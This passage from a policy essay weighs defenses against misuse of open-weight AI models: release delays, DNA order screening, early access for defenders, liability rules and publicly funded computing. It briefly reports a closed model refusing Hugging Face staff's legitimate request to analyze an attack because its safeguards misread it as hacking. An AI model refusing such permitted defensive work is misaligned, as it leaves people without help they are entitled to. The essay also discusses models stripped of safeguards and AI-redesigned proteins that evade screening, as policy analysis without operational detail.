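months, or not at all if the result is negative. Suppose the lag is five months and good forecasting adds six. A software company that needs two months to respond has plenty of time. A hospital network that needs 18 months is exposed for seven, and a vaccine program that needs 60 months is exposed for 49. Delaying open releases by three more months would cut the hospitals' exposure almost in half but hardly matter to the vaccine program. Delay is most valuable when a defense is nearly ready.

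Toner admits the buffer may be too short. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes already published models much better at hacking, or several threats might arrive together. The strategy is also meant to address misuse, not AI that escapes human control. It weakens step 3 by reducing the harm a model stripped of its safeguards can do, and step 5 by making a leak matter less once defenses are in place.

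Much of the cost of resilience falls on taxpayers and on organizations that have never built an AI model. Toner's suggestions include training for power and water companies, plans for recovering from a large cyberattack, stockpiles of protective equipment, and drugs that work against many viruses. Narayanan and Kapoor call the American government's resilience efforts so far underwhelming.

### Screening DNA orders

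The most developed measure against biological misuse is screening DNA orders. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to buy pieces of DNA. A supplier can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences, check who the customer is, and refuse or investigate a suspicious request. This screening works the same way whether the customer got advice from a model stripped of its safeguards, a closed model or a textbook.

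In the formula for added harm under step 3, screening raises *d*, the share of attacks that defenses stop. The invented poisoning example had no defense and 99 additional successful attacks a year. Screening that stopped 80% of them would leave about 20. Twenty successful pandemic attacks would still be far too many, so screening can't be the only defense.

Most large DNA suppliers already screen voluntarily. In 2024, as part of the AI executive order that Toner cites, the Biden administration told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In May he told officials to revise or replace the screening rules within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a replacement. Britain issued voluntary guidance in October 2024. None of these measures required every supplier to check every customer, so a buyer with private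 money could look for a careless supplier.

Suppliers also have to keep their screening software up to date. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI could redesign toxic proteins so that common screening tools missed many of them. The team worked with suppliers on a fix, and the updated tools caught about 97% of the redesigned sequences most likely to work. Suppliers can install such fixes as quickly as other software updates, so screening is one of the few biological defenses that can keep pace with AI.

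Screening DNA orders doesn't limit who may develop AI. The suppliers and their customers pay for it, and the cost per order is small. Machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory are harder to cover, but Bostrom and Howard both favored controls on them.

### Early access for defenders

For software, the equivalent measure is to let defenders use a new model before attackers can. Anthropic does this through Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to its strongest hacking models to find and fix flaws. OpenAI has a grant program for cybersecurity. Unlike most proposals in this area, such programs already exist, but companies run them voluntarily and choose who takes part.

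Early access weakens step 3 by using the lag between closed and open-weight models to find and repair software flaws. The developer pays part of the cost of running the model, and software makers pay people to check and repair what it finds. Organizations that don't install the repairs don't benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor, essayists for the Knight First Amendment Institute, call these programs important but, for this reason, insufficient. They also want AI-assisted testing for schools, hospitals, small businesses and power grids.

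An early-access program also makes defenders dependent on a few closed developers. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the site's staff asked a closed American model to analyze the attack. The model refused because its safeguards misclassified the request as attempted hacking. The staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own machines, according to Just Security. In June, Anthropic's partners had lost all access to Mythos 5 for two weeks because of a government order. An early-access program works best if defenders also have an open-weight model that nobody can switch off, even if it is several months older.

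### Rules on use and liability

Instead of licensing, Howard proposed regulating what people do with models and holding those who cause harm liable. This approach drops step 4 from the start. Hacking and fraud are already crimes, whatever tool the criminal uses. The clearest harm from open-weight models is fake sexual images of real people. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish such an image without consent and gives platforms 48 hours to remove one after a valid request.

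These rules deter people in proportion to the chance that someone will catch them. For a civil claim, the expected cost of causing harm is roughly

C = q × min(D, W)

where q is the chance that a victim identifies the culprit and wins, D is the damage and W is the culprit's wealth, since nobody can pay more than they have. Suppose the damage is $10 million. A company worth $1 billion, with a 50% chance of losing in court, faces an expected cost of $5 million and will take precautions. An anonymous attacker with $50,000 and a 1% chance of losing faces $500. Prison makes the threat more serious, but only for someone within reach of the police.

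Licenses have the same weakness. Kimi K3's license requires a company with more than $20 million in yearly revenue to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before selling access to the model. Large cloud providers will probably comply because they have lawyers and reputations to protect. But Meta's license prohibited military use of its open-weight models, and people linked to the Chinese military allegedly used one anyway.

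Liability can still hinder attackers indirectly, by giving the firms they use or target a reason to be careful. A cloud company might check customers who rent large amounts of computing, and a hospital might install updates sooner. But a firm's wealth also limits how much liability can motivate it. A startup with $20 million has little reason to spend more than that on preventing a disaster that would cost others $1 billion. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Compulsory insurance would help, but it would add another fixed cost that large developers can afford more easily.

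Lawmakers have to choose carefully whom to make liable. If publishers of model weights had to pay for everything that strangers did with altered copies, they would stop publishing, as critics of California's SB 1047 feared. A duty to test their models with the safeguards removed and disclose the results would give them a reason to be careful without driving them to stop. The European Union has taken a middle course with new product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026. The rules cover software, including AI, but exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds an open-weight model into a product it sells can still be liable.

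Rules on how people use AI are suited to fraud, harassment and ordinary hacking, where society can tolerate some failures and punish people afterward. They do little against someone who is willing to die or who attacks from a country that won't cooperate, and compensation after a pandemic would be nearly worthless.

### Paying for more developers

Governments can also work against causes of centralization other than fragile safeguards, above all the cost of computing. Konwinski proposes a research commons, funded by governments, donors and companies, where scientists from many institutions could use frontier-scale computing without joining a private laboratory. The proposal is modeled on the early internet, whose designers kept its basic protocols open even though telecommunications companies had strong reasons to close them. Konwinski doesn't expect a commons to match the budgets of the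 leading companies, but thinks it could explore designs and safety methods that they overlook.

Some public programs exist, but they are much smaller than private ones. Since 2024, the American government has run a pilot program that shares computing with researchers. In 2025, Swiss universities used a public supercomputer to train Apertus, a family of open models with published training data. Britain has a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware and a £500 million fund for domestic AI, according to Kahn. At about $1.30 to the pound, the hardware plan would cover less than two weeks of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure. The suspension of Fable 5 prompted the British government to study how much losing access to American models would harm the country.

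A public project doesn't have to build the leading model. Matching a model seven months after it appears costs about a fifth as much as building a new one, according to the estimate under step 6. If a new frontier model costs $5 billion, a group of countries could match it seven months later for about $1 billion of taxpayers' money. Their model would directly weaken step 6 by limiting what the leading developers can charge and giving other countries a fallback.

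The government that owns a public supercomputer also has a say over who may use it. Universities from several countries would be more independent if they shared control and could publish their results without permission.

More open-weight developers could make misuse worse, because each strong model is another one that people can strip of its safeguards. Public funders could reduce this danger by requiring data filtering or modular training, so that the published version lacks the most dangerous knowledge. Several countries or companies could publish such models, which would also make users less dependent on China. Mistral, Nvidia, Google and the Allen Institute for AI already publish weights outside China. But safer models don't remove dangerous ones from circulation, so funding them works best alongside a test that applies to everyone.

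### What would still work against a biological threat

The table shows which steps each policy weakens and how useful the policy would be if models stripped of their safeguards gave many people the ability to start an outbreak.

| Policy | Steps it weakens | Who pays | Use against a biological threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional release by developers | 4, 6 | Developers, users who lose a download | High, if the limit is fixed and all developers adopt it |
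| Mandatory testing | 4; also 6 if smaller developers are exempt | Developers, taxpayers | High, if China takes part |
| DNA screening | 3, 5 | DNA suppliers and their customers | Considerable, but incomplete |
| Vaccines, stockpiles and disease monitoring | 3, 5 | Taxpayers | High eventually, low at first |
| Early access for defenders | 3 | Closed developers, software owners | Low |
| Rules on use and liability | 4, 5 | Companies, courts and police | Low |
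| Public computing and open research | 6 | Taxpayers, donors | None, or harmful without filtering |
| Safer open-weight models | 2, 6 | Developers, public funders | Some, if no equally capable dangerous model is available |

In the biological case, screening DNA orders and testing models before release matter most. Screening can start before anyone knows how dangerous the models are, and it does little harm if the danger turns out to be exaggerated. Testing is the only policy in the table that could keep a newly dangerous ability from being released before slower defenses are ready.

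The test would need a fixed limit, because under DeepSeek's standard, a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would more easily qualify for publication once a rival had published a similar one. A regulator should still refuse to allow its publication, since a second such model makes the first harder to suppress and may be easier to use. Such a model would justify a version of step 4.

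The restriction could still be narrow. A developer whose model failed the test because of its biology knowledge could remove that knowledge, pass the test and publish the rest, while approved laboratories used the full version on a server. The number of developers would not have to fall. The rule would become less effective over time, as cheaper training let people who never submit a model for testing build models with the same ability. If it held for three years, governments would need to use that time to extend DNA screening to every supplier, build up stockpiles and prepare vaccine factories. A government that did not would face the choice between surveillance and exposure that Howard and Bostrom described.
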